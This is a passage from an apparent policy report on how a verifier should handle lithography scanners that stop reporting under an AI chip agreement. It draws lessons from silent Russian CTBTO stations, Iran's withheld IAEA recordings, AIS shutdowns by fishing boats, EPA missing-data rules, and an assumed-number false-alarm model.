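| Bilibino | 13 August | Uncertain, perhaps 15–18 August | Sending again |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | None given | Sending again |

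Russian officials told the CTBTO that Dubna and Kirov were having "communication and network issues", according to The Fiji Times. On 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary" for any country. The Kremlin's spokesman said the same day that he didn't know whom the stations reported to. Ryabkov's statement doesn't contradict the first explanation, but Russia would have had little need to insist on its right to stop sending data if the network had simply failed.

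Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino had resumed reporting and were "currently backfilling data" (RFE/RL, *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuels Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast*). Backfilling means sending stored records late, so the outage at these two stations was at least partly a loss of the communications link. It is unclear from news reports that August whether the missing data from Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo ever arrived. Anne Pellegrino, a researcher at Middlebury's James Martin Center, thought the stations had probably kept recording (Bushuev and Lasica 2019, *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*).

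A station that had lost only its link could have kept its filters and measurements. If its detector had stopped too, someone could still have measured the filters later, although the shortest-lived substances would have decayed by then. But if someone had switched off the pump, the air would have blown past unsampled, and nobody could have collected it later.

### Why the silence looked deliberate

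Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo stopped reporting in roughly the order in which the plume would have reached them. Jeffrey Lewis, also of the James Martin Center, called the pattern "fairly suspicious" because the stations most likely to detect the plume were the ones that were down. Russia also had a plausible motive for withholding the data, because an expert who knows the proportions of different radioactive isotopes can tell what kind of nuclear accident produced them, as Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna, told Bushuev and Lasica. Russia's Defence Ministry both operated the stations and conducted the missile test, according to Meduza (2019).

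The clustering of the outages was the other main argument. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reported a calculation by his colleague Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently go quiet within days of each other. A simpler calculation shows how the result depends on the ordinary failure rate. If each station is out of action for a fraction *q* of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that at least five of seven are out at a given moment is:

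P = 21q⁵(1 − q)² + 7q⁶(1 − q) + q⁷

Radionuclide particle stations worldwide failed to deliver usable data about 4.5% of the time in 2024. At that rate, the chance of five unrelated breakdowns would be about 1 in 290,000. At the 2014 failure rate of about 17%, it would be about 1 in 460. Unrelated breakdowns would be a poor explanation at either rate.

The calculation assumes that the stations fail independently, but five stations with the same operator, and perhaps some of the same communications equipment, could all go quiet because of a single fault. It makes coincidence very unlikely, but it can't distinguish an order to stop transmitting from a shared fault. The pattern of the outages is weak evidence against a shared fault. A single broken router would probably have silenced the stations together, whereas these stopped in at least two steps three days apart, and two others kept sending.

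Other details fit a cover-up less well. A station that collected air on 10 August would normally not have finished measuring it until about 13 August, so anyone trying to hide the plume could have waited a few days after it arrived before cutting the link. The close match between the two columns of dates is therefore weaker evidence of a cover-up than it looks, though a nervous official might well have acted early.

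Peleduy is also hard to interpret. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) lists it among the stations that received new equipment that year and then passed a new technical check. The report doesn't give a month, so the work may have had nothing to do with the August outage, but an outsider who only counted the stations that stopped reporting would miss this kind of innocent cause. Without Peleduy, the chance that four or more of the other six were out at once is still only about 1 in 18,000 at the 2024 rate.

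Even proof that Russia had switched the stations off would not have shown that it had conducted a nuclear test. The treaty bans nuclear explosions, and the accident was probably the failure of a small reactor in a missile engine. Pollack suggested that Russia might have wanted to avoid alarm at home or keep foreign governments from working out the engine's design. Russia's weather service later listed isotopes it had detected in nearby Severodvinsk, and Pollack wrote that these confirmed nuclear fission but revealed little else. Similarly, if a fab disconnected a scanner to protect a recipe, a verifier would have good reason to think the fab was hiding something but little idea whether the agreement prohibited what it was hiding.

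### How often the network fails anyway

The CTBTO publishes figures that show how often its communications links are normally down. It requires the contractor that runs the network to keep the links available 99.5% of the time over any 12 months. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the availability in 2025 as 96.6%, so an average link was down for about 12 days. The CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites. Without those sites, the figure was 99.60%. In 2019, the year of the Russian outages, availability was 98.32%, or 99.93% after adjustment.

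The adjusted figure is a fair way to judge a contractor, who can't prevent a power cut in someone else's building. The unadjusted figure should matter more to a verifier, who learns nothing from a station without power, whoever is to blame. Adjusting the figure also requires deciding which outages to excuse, and under an AI agreement the fab and the verifier could disagree.

A link can work even when the station behind it has failed, so the CTBTO also measures how much usable data its stations deliver. The 2014 averages below come from *Operation of International Monitoring System Network* (Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues, 2015), and the 2024 averages come from the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025).

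| Type of station | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 95.70% | 87.82% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 86.07% | 84.14% |
| Infrasound (very low-frequency sound) | 97.68% | 97.54% |
| Hydroacoustic (sound in the sea) | 88.78% | 84.52% |
| Radionuclide, particles | 83.01% | 95.53% |
| Radionuclide, noble gases | 75.06% | 87.32% |

Even the particle stations, which improved greatly over the decade, lost an average of 16 days each in 2024. The primary seismic stations got worse, so a verifier cannot assume that a network will become steadily more reliable as its operators gain experience. Equipment ages, and in 2025 the CTBTO was replacing or had just replaced major parts at dozens of its stations, including Peleduy and Bilibino.

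According to Nikolova and colleagues, since 2013 the CTBTO has given a seismic or sound station no credit for data if its sensor is giving no input or its signal never changes, even if messages are still arriving in Vienna. A radionuclide measurement counts only after an analyst has reviewed and categorised it. An agreement on scanners could adopt the first rule by treating a wafer counter's readings as missing data if the count doesn't change while the machine draws full power.

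Some outages also last much longer than the average. Forest fires stopped the radionuclide station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, from August to October 2023, according to Tchekounang Njila and Ekimov's *Air Quality Impact on the Sampling Possibilities of the International Monitoring System*. That outage was much longer than those at Peleduy and Bilibino, but nobody had reason to suspect a cover-up, because the smoke was visible in satellite images. The cause of an outage can matter more than its length when outsiders can check the cause.

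Repairs can take months for mundane reasons. The CTBTO complained in its 2019 report that slow shipping and customs clearance delayed the return of broken stations to service. A host government could prolong an outage this way unintentionally, or do so deliberately and use customs as cover. At Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, the CTBTO had to plan a mission by ship to repair an undersea cable. The computers that record the station's data are on shore, so a cable break loses whatever the underwater microphones would have picked up. A scanner's counter should therefore keep its own copy of the record inside the machine, so that the data survives if a cable or gateway fails.

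### Iran withholds the recordings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Iran has a binding safeguards agreement with the agency, under which inspectors visit its declared nuclear sites and account for the material there. In a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran accepted further monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The monitoring included cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran's parliament responded in December 2020 with a law to end the extra monitoring unless sanctions were lifted, and the government put it into effect on 23 February 2021.

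Two days before that, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had agreed a temporary arrangement in Tehran that avoided a complete break in monitoring. The cameras would go on recording for up to three months, but Iran would keep the recordings. It would give them to the agency if the United States lifted its sanctions and erase them otherwise.

Iran extended the arrangement by a month, to 24 June 2021, and then let it lapse without saying clearly what would happen to the recordings. The cameras' memory would eventually fill up, and in September Iran and the agency agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and change the memory cards. The cards would stay in Iran under the seals of both parties, which gave some protection against Iran altering the recordings or the agency taking them without the other's knowledge.

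Seals could not protect one recording from a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, because it had already disappeared. In June 2021 an attack that Iran called sabotage damaged the workshop. Iran removed the four cameras there, and when inspectors examined them, one had been destroyed and its memory was missing. Iran moved production to another site, where new cameras did not start working until the following winter. The agency had lost the recording as well as the remote link, and it could not establish independently how many parts the workshop had made in the meantime.

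On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's governing board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. Iran responded by having 27 cameras removed, which ended the recording as well as the access. Grossi said that about 40 other cameras, used under the basic safeguards agreement, would stay. He warned that the agency would be unable to reconstruct what had happened unless Iran restored the equipment within three or four weeks. Iran did not restore it in that time.

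### What inspectors mean by "continuity of knowledge"

Inspectors cannot count everything in a country again on each visit. They measure something once, then rely on seals, cameras and records to show that nobody has moved or changed it since. They call this unbroken chain of evidence "continuity of knowledge". If the chain breaks, they have to measure everything again, and some of it may be out of sight.

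Suppose inspectors had counted 1,000 centrifuge rotors before the cameras stopped, and later found 1,400 in Iran's declared enrichment halls. With complete recordings, they could confirm that the workshops had made only 400 in between. Without the recordings, they couldn't rule out that the workshops had made 900 and sent 500 to a hidden site, because they would find 1,400 rotors in the halls either way.

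The IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges and their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It concluded that it could not restore that continuity, and that any new starting count would take a long time and remain uncertain. Iran could still release the sealed recordings, but they would only cover the period up to June 2022. Some cameras went back into centrifuge workshops in 2023, and their recordings again stayed in Iran.

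The position worsened after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but by November the IAEA said it had also lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium, including about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. This was a much more serious loss, because the basic safeguards agreement, which Iran had continued to accept in 2021, covers that material. At the start of 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

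### Explained silence can do more harm

Iran had announced that no recordings would leave the country after 23 February 2021, so their absence gave almost no warning of diversion. None would arrive whether its workshops were diverting rotors or Iran was only putting pressure on Washington. The announcement did give the IAEA time to arrange, before the cut-off, for the cameras to keep recording. The CTBTO had no notice before the Russian stations stopped reporting, so the missing data was a stronger warning sign, but the organization could not prepare for the loss.

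The damage depended much more on whether recording continued. If all five Russian stations had kept their filters and measurements, the CTBTO could eventually have recovered all their data. Iran's cameras also kept recording at first, so the IAEA might have recovered most of the record after an early settlement. Once recording stopped in June 2022, the gap grew every day, and even an honest explanation would not have helped the IAEA count rotors.

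A rule that excuses closures if the fab announces them would therefore be risky. If a fab gives a week's notice that it will disconnect its scanners for six months, the notice prevents a false alarm, but the verifier still won't know what the fab produced in that time. Limiting the length of closures and requiring fabs to keep the counters running would protect the verifier far better than notice does.

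### Who had a duty to report?

Ryabkov had a reasonable legal argument. The test-ban treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications were still missing in 2025. Russia had ratified it by 2019 (it withdrew its ratification in 2023), but the network was running provisionally, ahead of the treaty's entry into force. The CTBTO signs agreements with host countries on matters such as maintenance and customs duties, but only 50 of 89 hosts had signed one by the end of 2025.

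The CTBTO therefore had few options in August 2019. It could ask the station operators what was wrong, tell its members, publish a simulation and look at data from stations in other countries. Zerbo publicly asked the operators about the problem and released a simulation, and he thanked the Russian operators warmly when two stations resumed sending data. The organization could not send inspectors, because the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. Even then, inspections would be only for establishing whether a nuclear explosion had taken place, so Russia could have objected to an inspection of a failed missile engine.

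The IAEA had a stronger legal position for some, but not all, of the monitoring it lost. Iran's basic safeguards duties were binding throughout, and the agency kept inspecting declared sites after February 2021, but the workshop cameras depended on the 2015 deal. Iran argued that it could suspend those measures because the United States had broken the deal, and the European parties disagreed. The agency's board could also censure Iran or report it to the UN Security Council.

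But in June 2022, when the board used its power to follow up one set of unanswered questions, Iran retaliated by removing monitoring that existed only with its consent. If an inspected party can withdraw data at will, the verifier has a reason to keep quiet about violations so that it doesn't lose the data. To avoid this, an agreement on scanners would have to make telemetry legally binding, so that a fab that removed the counters in response to criticism would be committing a further breach.

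### Terms for a silent scanner

For chipmaking, the most useful part of the Iranian arrangement is the sealed memory cards. A fab that refused a live connection might accept a counter that stored its totals on site, off the network and under two seals, until inspectors collected them on a fixed date. Video fills a memory card within months, but a small chip could hold decades of daily wafer totals. The arrangement could not let the fab or its government withhold the totals until some other dispute was settled, as Iran's did, because the verifier might then receive them only after the undeclared chips were already in use.

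An agreement could set deadlines so that the consequences grow the longer a fab stays silent. For example, it might give the fab two days to explain a lost connection and two weeks to deliver the missing records, after which the verifier could visit. If Russia had accepted those terms for its stations, "communication and network issues" would have been an adequate answer for Dubna on 12 August. By 24 August, Russia would have had to produce the filters and measurements or let someone inspect the station.

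An agreement should assign each duty to a party that can fulfil it. A Chinese fab that has lost its link to ASML because of a servicing ban can't restore that link, but it can keep a counter running and let an inspector read it. If the agreement required this, failing to hand over the records or admit the inspector would itself be a violation, and a verifier could act without first proving why a scanner had stopped reporting. Without that requirement, the verifier could ask the fab for an explanation, and the fab could reply, as Ryabkov did, that sending the data had always been voluntary.

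## Fishing trackers and power-plant monitors: two ways to treat missing data

The Russian and Iranian silences were rare enough for diplomats to argue over each one. People who track fishing boats or regulate power plants lose data every day, so they need routine rules for handling the gaps. Fishing researchers try to work out which boats switched off their transmitters on purpose. When a power plant's monitor fails, American pollution rules replace the missing data with an estimate, whatever caused the failure. The longer the failure lasts, the less favourable the estimate becomes to the plant.

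### Why a fishing boat disappears

Ships use a radio system called the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to avoid collisions. A moving ship broadcasts its position, course and speed every 2 to 10 seconds, as Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues explain in *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (2023). The signal travels only 20 to 40 kilometres along the surface, but satellites pick it up far out at sea, and researchers use the satellite data to follow fishing fleets. A captain who wants privacy can turn the transmitter off, generally without penalty, according to *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern* by Global Fishing Watch, an organisation that maps fishing from such data.

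Many gaps have more ordinary causes. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) lists two: too many ships transmitting in one place, and poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver. A satellite also has to be overhead to receive anything.

### Sorting the gaps

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, a study in the journal *Science Advances*, tried to pick out the deliberate gaps. They started with more than 28 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2019 and kept a gap only if it met four conditions:

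- It lasted at least 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies widely over shorter periods.
- It began more than 50 nautical miles from shore. Closer in, crowded radio channels and the switch between shore receivers and satellites cause many gaps.
- It began where satellites normally picked up more than 10 positions per vessel per day.
- Satellites had picked up at least 14 positions from that vessel in the 12 hours before the gap.

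If a boat met all four conditions, its signal had been coming in clearly, in a place with good reception, and then disappeared for half a day or more. The researchers chose the last condition by testing different thresholds on a set of labelled gaps from exactEarth, a satellite-data company.

They found 55,368 suspected disabling events, involving more than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters. The events hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea. The lower figure includes at most two weeks of each gap.

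The researchers then compared where boats went silent with where they fished normally. Boats went silent more often near loitering cargo ships, which may have been collecting catches at sea, and near the edges of other countries' waters. One vessel, the *Oyang 77*, disabled its AIS nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with fishing there illegally. But some boats also went silent in areas with pirates, and some probably did so over rich fishing grounds to keep competitors away.

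American trawlers off Alaska probably had that last motive. They also carry a separate government tracker that they cannot legally switch off and competitors cannot read, so American officials could still follow them when they disappeared from public view. TSMC might accept a similar arrangement, in which a verifier could see its wafer counts but other chipmakers could not.

### How reliable is the sorting?

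On the labelled gaps, 86% of those that the method flagged as deliberate really were, according to the labels. It wrongly flagged 3.72% of the accidental ones. Welch and colleagues also give a combined score of 0.739 on a measure called F0.5, which rewards avoiding false accusations more than catching every case:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

*P* is the share of flagged gaps that were deliberate, and *R* is the share of deliberate gaps that the method flagged. Substituting 0.739 and 0.86 gives an *R* of about 0.47, so the method probably missed around half of the deliberate gaps in the test. That is acceptable for mapping suspicious areas, but it might not be for a verifier looking for one hidden production run.

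The 86% also depends on the share of labelled gaps in the test that were deliberate, which the published figures imply was about a third. If 5% of gaps at sea were deliberate, and the method performed equally well on each kind, only about 40% of the gaps it flagged would be deliberate. Nobody knows the true share at sea. The labels may also be inferences, since few captains admit to switching off a transmitter.

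Even a correct label does not show whether an event was legal, because rules on AIS differ by country, region and vessel size. Welch and colleagues could not confirm which of the events were illegal.

### Later work on the same problem

Bernabé and colleagues wanted an alert while the ship was still missing. They trained a neural network on data from four Norwegian satellites to predict from a ship's last 25 messages whether another should arrive within ten minutes. If the network predicted a message and none came, the system raised an alert. In a test on 2.25 million gaps of more than ten minutes, it marked 8,868 as abnormal, or about one in 250.

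The network forecast the next message with over 99% accuracy, but the researchers had no confirmed deliberate shutdowns to test it on, and they say they cannot guarantee its accuracy at finding them. Their best evidence is a cluster of around 50 fishing vessels that went silent 10 to 20 times each near Argentina in 2020. The conservation group Oceana had described the same pattern in a report.

Other research suggests that technical faults account for most missing activity. In *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*, deliberate disabling explained only 11% to 16% of the fishing activity missing from AIS data. *Identification of suspicious behaviour through anomalies in the tracking data* (2022) looks for places with more anomalies than randomly scattered equipment faults would produce, rather than judging each gap on its own.

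None of these methods can find a boat that never transmits. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, which used radar images from 2017 to 2021, found that 72% to 76% of the industrial fishing it mapped did not appear in public tracking. Similarly, a system that checked whether declared scanners had stopped reporting would miss an undeclared one.

Global Fishing Watch still uses the four conditions. Its technical guide, *Gaps*, warns that the organisation has not updated the reception map for data after 2020, although satellite reception has improved significantly since then. On 22 April 2026, Global Fishing Watch changed its data supplier, and coverage of the South China Sea fell sharply even though the boats had not changed their behaviour. China's annual fishing ban began there a few days later, which made it hard to tell how much of the drop came from boats staying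 in port. A verifier that changed its software or network supplier could create the same confusion, and should probably avoid doing so just before a fab's scheduled shutdown.

Perhaps because of these limits, Global Fishing Watch treats a suspected shutdown as a sign of possible wrongdoing rather than proof. Its *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* lists suspected disabling as one of 11 risk indicators for illegal fishing and counts other unexplained gaps separately, so users can see how often a boat disappeared from tracking without assuming that its captain meant to hide.

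### Which clues work for a scanner?

| Clue | Use with ships | Counterpart for a scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reception | Ignore gaps where satellites often miss ships | Past reliability of the fab's server and network |
| Signal just before the gap | Look for clear reception, then sudden silence | Steady heartbeats, then sudden silence |
| Length of the gap | Ignore gaps under 12 hours | Minimum set by how often the scanner reports |
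| Other transmitters nearby | Check whether many ships vanished together | Check other machines on the same server and at other fabs |
| Location | Look for borders, cargo ships and pirates | None, because the scanner stays put |

Reception should be easier to judge for a scanner than for a ship, because a scanner uses the same cables every day, while a ship's coverage varies as it and the satellites move. After a few months, a verifier would know how often the scanner's connection normally failed. But a sudden stop is weaker evidence of deliberate disconnection in a fab, because a broken gateway cuts off a machine's data as abruptly as a closed firewall does.

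Each machine's own habits also help. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026), which looks for interference with satellite navigation, marks a gap as unusual when it exceeds

T = max(T_min, κ × m)

where *m* is the ship's median interval between messages, κ is a chosen multiplier, and T_min is a floor that screens out brief interruptions. If a ship's messages normally arrive six minutes apart, a multiplier of 5 and a floor of 20 minutes would mark any gap over 30 minutes. The same method treats an outage on one ship as a possible fault in its receiver, and simultaneous outages on several ships as a sign of regional interference.

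That comparison works less well inside a fab. Ships in the same area usually have different owners, so one captain is unlikely to be responsible if they all go silent at once. All the scanners in a fab have the same owner, who could disconnect them together. A verifier would learn more if scanners at several competing companies stopped reporting at once, since those companies would be unlikely to coordinate a violation.

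Nothing directly replaces location as a clue, but timing might help. A verifier could look more closely at a scanner that went silent just as its fab approached a production limit. Unlike a fishing boat, a scanner can also keep a running count of the wafers it processes. If the verifier trusts that count, it can subtract the reading before the gap from the reading after it to find how many wafers were processed in between, without guessing anyone's intent.

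### How power plants fill in missing readings

Most American power plants that burn fossil fuels must measure their emissions continuously and report hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every quarter. Under the federal regulation *40 CFR Part 72*, one allowance permits a plant to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide (SO₂). The EPA deducts allowances for the tons a plant emits, including tons it had to estimate because data were missing.

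Another part of the regulations, 40 CFR Part 75, specifies the estimate. It depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, which the plant recalculates every hour:

availability = hours with valid data in the last 8,760 operating hours / 8,760

*Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations) excludes hours when a plant is not operating, so a shutdown does not count as a monitoring failure.

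The thresholds for SO₂ come from eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. Nine in ten readings are at or below the 90th percentile.

| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | Over 24 hours: 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours just before and after | Over 8 hours: 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if higher |
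| 80% to under 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | Same |
| Under 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially produce | Same |

Suppose a plant's monitor fails for 30 hours. It read 190 parts per million (ppm) of SO₂ in the hour before and 210 in the hour after. At the average of 200 ppm, the plant emits one ton of SO₂ an hour. Over the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 250 ppm, the 95th was 300 and the maximum was 400. The plant could reach 1,000 ppm. If its emissions stayed at 200 ppm throughout the outage, it released 30 tons.

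| Availability | Substitute reading | Tons charged |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 250 ppm | 37.5 |
| 93% | 300 ppm | 45 |
| 85% | 400 ppm | 60 |
| 75% | 1,000 ppm | 150 |

For the same failure, the plant with the worst record must surrender four times as many allowances as the plant with the best. The number also jumps when a gap passes a time limit. At 97% availability, a 24-hour gap would count as 24 tons and a 25-hour gap as 31.25 tons, because the higher reading applies to the whole gap. This gives technicians a good reason to finish repairs within 24 hours when they can.

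A previously perfect monitor would have to fail for more than 438 operating hours, about 18 days, before its availability fell below 95%, and for more than 73 days before it fell below 80%. The rule is therefore lenient toward a first failure but harsh toward monitors that fail repeatedly or for months.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the plant can avoid substitution altogether if a certified backup monitor recorded the data. A plant with equipment that removes SO₂ from its exhaust can also use lower values in the two worst brackets if it shows that the equipment was working properly during the gap.

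Plants lose little data under this system. EPA (2021) reports that they measured 99.4% of the required hourly data from 2015 to 2019 and had to substitute 0.9% of the data for SO₂ concentration. EPA says the rule gives plants an incentive to keep gaps short, which is plausible, but its figures don't compare these plants with similar ones outside the rule. About 42% of the substituted hours fell in the category most likely to overstate emissions, so plants do receive the harsh values in practice.

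A dishonest plant could still exploit the lenient bracket by letting emissions rise only while the monitor was off. If the gap lasted less than a day, the plant would pay for the lower level measured before and after the gap.

### Guessing at intent or charging for the gap

The two systems serve different needs. A coast guard with one patrol boat has to decide which silent vessel to chase, so even an imperfect guess about intent is useful. A wrong guess wastes a trip and perhaps damages an innocent captain's reputation.

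When a plant's emissions data are missing, the EPA can deduct allowances based on an estimate, without judging the plant's motives. This works only because the plant has a duty to report, a limited number of allowances and a physical maximum that caps the estimate. A captain who can legally turn off AIS has no comparable allowances to deduct.

The power-plant approach could work for scanners if an agreement gave each fab a production quota, because estimated production could count against the quota. It would work badly under an outright ban on AI chips, where any estimate above zero would amount to accusing the fab of a violation.

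### Treating a silent scanner as running flat out

The simplest version would count a scanner as running at full capacity whenever it stops reporting. The earlier hypothetical fab processes 30,000 wafers a month, with 20 EUV exposures per wafer. If that work is spread evenly over its five scanners, each averages 4,000 wafer passes a day and could make 5,280 at its rated speed.

If one scanner stops reporting for three days, the verifier counts 15,840 passes when the scanner probably made about 12,000. The difference equals 192 wafers, or 0.64% of the month's output. If the site's server fails and all five scanners stop reporting for that long, the overcount is 960 wafers, or 3.2%. A fab close to its quota would want to restore the link quickly, but it could tolerate the overcount.

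If the verifier counts a silent scanner as having run at full speed, it does not need to infer the fab's intent or catch secret production. A fab that secretly ran the scanner would gain nothing, because the verifier would already have counted every wafer the scanner could have made.

The overcount is much larger for an idle machine. If a scanner were switched off for a month, the verifier would count about 7,900 wafers that it never made. Part 75 avoids this by counting only the hours when a plant operates. To do the same, a verifier would need evidence that the scanner was off, such as readings from a sealed power meter.

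Filling short gaps with the scanner's recent average would be more lenient, but it would let a dishonest fab hide some production. The fab could hide up to 1,280 passes a day, or 64 wafers' worth, on one of the busy scanners, and 264 wafers' worth a day on a scanner whose recent average was zero. An agreement might therefore use the average for busy scanners and full capacity for supposedly idle ones, unless the fab could prove that they were off.

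The assumption that a scanner ran at full capacity while disconnected would be least believable for the older immersion scanners in China. If 300 of them sent no data for a year, and the verifier assumed that each made its theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes, at 116 passes and 12 working dies per wafer, it would attribute about 74 million dies to China. That is more than 46 times Huawei's reported target for 2026. No country has the orders or the supporting equipment to run all 300 at full capacity.

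In a pollution market, an inflated estimate mainly costs the plant money, but in an agreement between rival governments, someone might mistake the 74 million for intelligence about Chinese production and demand a larger quota in response. The verifier would have to publish measured output and penalty charges separately, and explain that the charges were not its best guess of what the fabs had made.

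### When someone else cuts the link

The incentive also works only if the party being charged can fix the problem, as a power plant can by repairing its monitor. A Chinese fab that loses its link under a servicing ban cannot, so charging it for full capacity would punish it for a decision by the US or Dutch government. Those governments could also use up a rival's production quota by revoking a licence.

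Excusing every gap caused by sanctions would let the fab produce unobserved for as long as the ban lasted. It would be fairer to count missing records against the fab, rather than a missing connection, so that a fab with a sealed on-site counter would be held responsible only for what it had made. Part 75 treats backup monitors in a similar way.

Part 75 requires a separate backup system to be certified before the gap begins, and the same condition would matter here. ASML's engineers may be best able to confirm that a counter records every exposure, but a servicing ban could keep them out of the fab. The verifier would need to have the counter installed and tested while those engineers still had access.

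## A silence alarm for 314 scanners, worked through

To decide how long a scanner may stay silent before someone investigates, a verifier would want to know how often scanners lose contact for innocent reasons, and for how long. Neither ASML nor PDF Solutions appears to have published either figure. The closest is the 99.904% availability that PDF Solutions claims for the secureWISE server alone, but the company doesn't say how many outages there were or how long they lasted. The figure may also be old, because Telit, which used to own secureWISE, advertised the same percentage.

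An example with assumed numbers can still show how an alarm would behave and which unknowns matter most. The one below uses EUV scanners because, in the document about China that Hindustan Times described, ASML said how many are operating.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners in operation | 314 | ASML's own count |
| Innocent outages per scanner | 4 a year | Assumed |
| Average length of an outage | 6 hours | Assumed |
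| Real cut-offs in the whole fleet | 1 every ten years | Assumed |
| Sites with EUV scanners | 20 | Assumed |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 20 | Assumed |
| Scanner speed | 185 wafers an hour | ASML demonstration |

A real cut-off here means that a fab disconnects a scanner to hide a violation.

Four six-hour outages add up to 24 hours a year, nearly three times the downtime implied by the server's 99.904% uptime. The extra hours allow for failures elsewhere on the route, such as in the "last mile" connections to the fab and to ASML. *Equipment and Fab Integration Solutions* (Reback and Gerhardt, 2025) shows both connections.

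Data from another industry suggest that the assumptions are reasonable. In *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability*, Meza, Xu and colleagues (2018) studied the network between Facebook's data centres for 18 months. A typical edge node, the point where a site joins the network, failed about five times a year and took about 10 hours to recover on average. But each node has at least three links and fails only when all are down, so a fab with a single outside line might do worse.

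### Why scanners lose contact

Many outages probably begin with routine work on the network. MaisonBisson's *Common root causes of intra data center network incidents at Facebook* reproduces a table from the Facebook study that attributes 17% of incidents inside the data centres to maintenance, including software upgrades. Failed hardware and wrong settings caused 13% each, software bugs 12%, and accidents such as disconnecting the wrong device 11%. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), a thesis that includes the same research, reports twice as many human errors as hardware errors. A fab's gateway could fail in any of these ways, and PDF Solutions updates its servers as often as daily, but no public record shows how long the resulting outages last.

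A power cut can stop a scanner without breaking its link. Construction work severed an underground cable at a TSMC fab in Tainan late one morning, and most of the power was back by seven that evening, according to Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC suffers power outage at Tainan chip fab complex*. Backup generators kept some systems running. If the network was one of them, the secureWISE server could have reported that the scanners were off.

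A fab can stop production without losing its own power. In September 2025, a power failure at a gas supplier halted TSMC's Arizona fab for at least a few hours, according to Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped*. The fab still had electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*, so its scanners could have kept sending heartbeats while printing nothing.

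A scanner can be down for several weeks longer than its link. During a winter storm in February 2021, Samsung shut down part of its fab in Austin, Texas, after the local utility warned of a blackout, according to Evertiq's *Texas winter to impair global 12-Inch wafer foundry capacity*. KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze* reported that power returned four days later, but production wasn't close to normal until late March. A verifier who estimated link outages from lost production would record an outage of more than a month, although the network might have been back within four days.

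Earthquakes can mislead in the same way. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC evacuated some workers and temporarily halted operations after a strong earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024. According to TrendForce, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within 10 hours and all of it before the end of the third day. The fabs never lost power and the EUV scanners were undamaged, so the scanners' links may have worked throughout.

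Malware is more likely to cut the links themselves, because a company may shut down healthy systems to protect them. After an attack on 5 July 2020, the foundry group X-FAB (2020) halted all its IT systems and stopped production at all six of its sites. Eight days later it had restarted one site and expected the others to follow within a week. It had also brought forward some planned shutdowns, so the attack did not cause all of the lost production.

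Policy closures are the hardest to estimate. Farah, writing for the American toolmaker Applied Materials, says customers fully control access to the server that collects data from their tools. Closures might last an hour or several months, and no fab seems to publish a record of them.

### From outages to false alarms

If the verifier sounds an alarm whenever a scanner has been silent for longer than a set time, the expected number of false alarms a year is

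A = N × λ × P(D > T)

- A is the expected number of false alarms a year.
- N is the number of scanners.
- λ is the average number of innocent outages per scanner per year.
- D is the length of an outage.
- T is the threshold, the time the verifier waits before sounding the alarm.
- P(D > T) is the probability that an outage lasts longer than the threshold.

With 314 scanners and four outages each, the fleet has 1,256 innocent outages a year, or more than three a day. The verifier needs an alarm threshold that most of them do not reach.

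The simplest assumption about length is that an outage is equally likely to end in any given hour, however long it has already lasted. Lengths then follow an exponential distribution, in which

P(D > T) = e^(−T/m)

and m is the average length. With an average of six hours, about 1.8% of outages last more than 24 hours, which gives about 23 false alarms a year. Only about six in a million last more than 72 hours. A three-day threshold would therefore give 0.008 false alarms a year, or one every 130 years.

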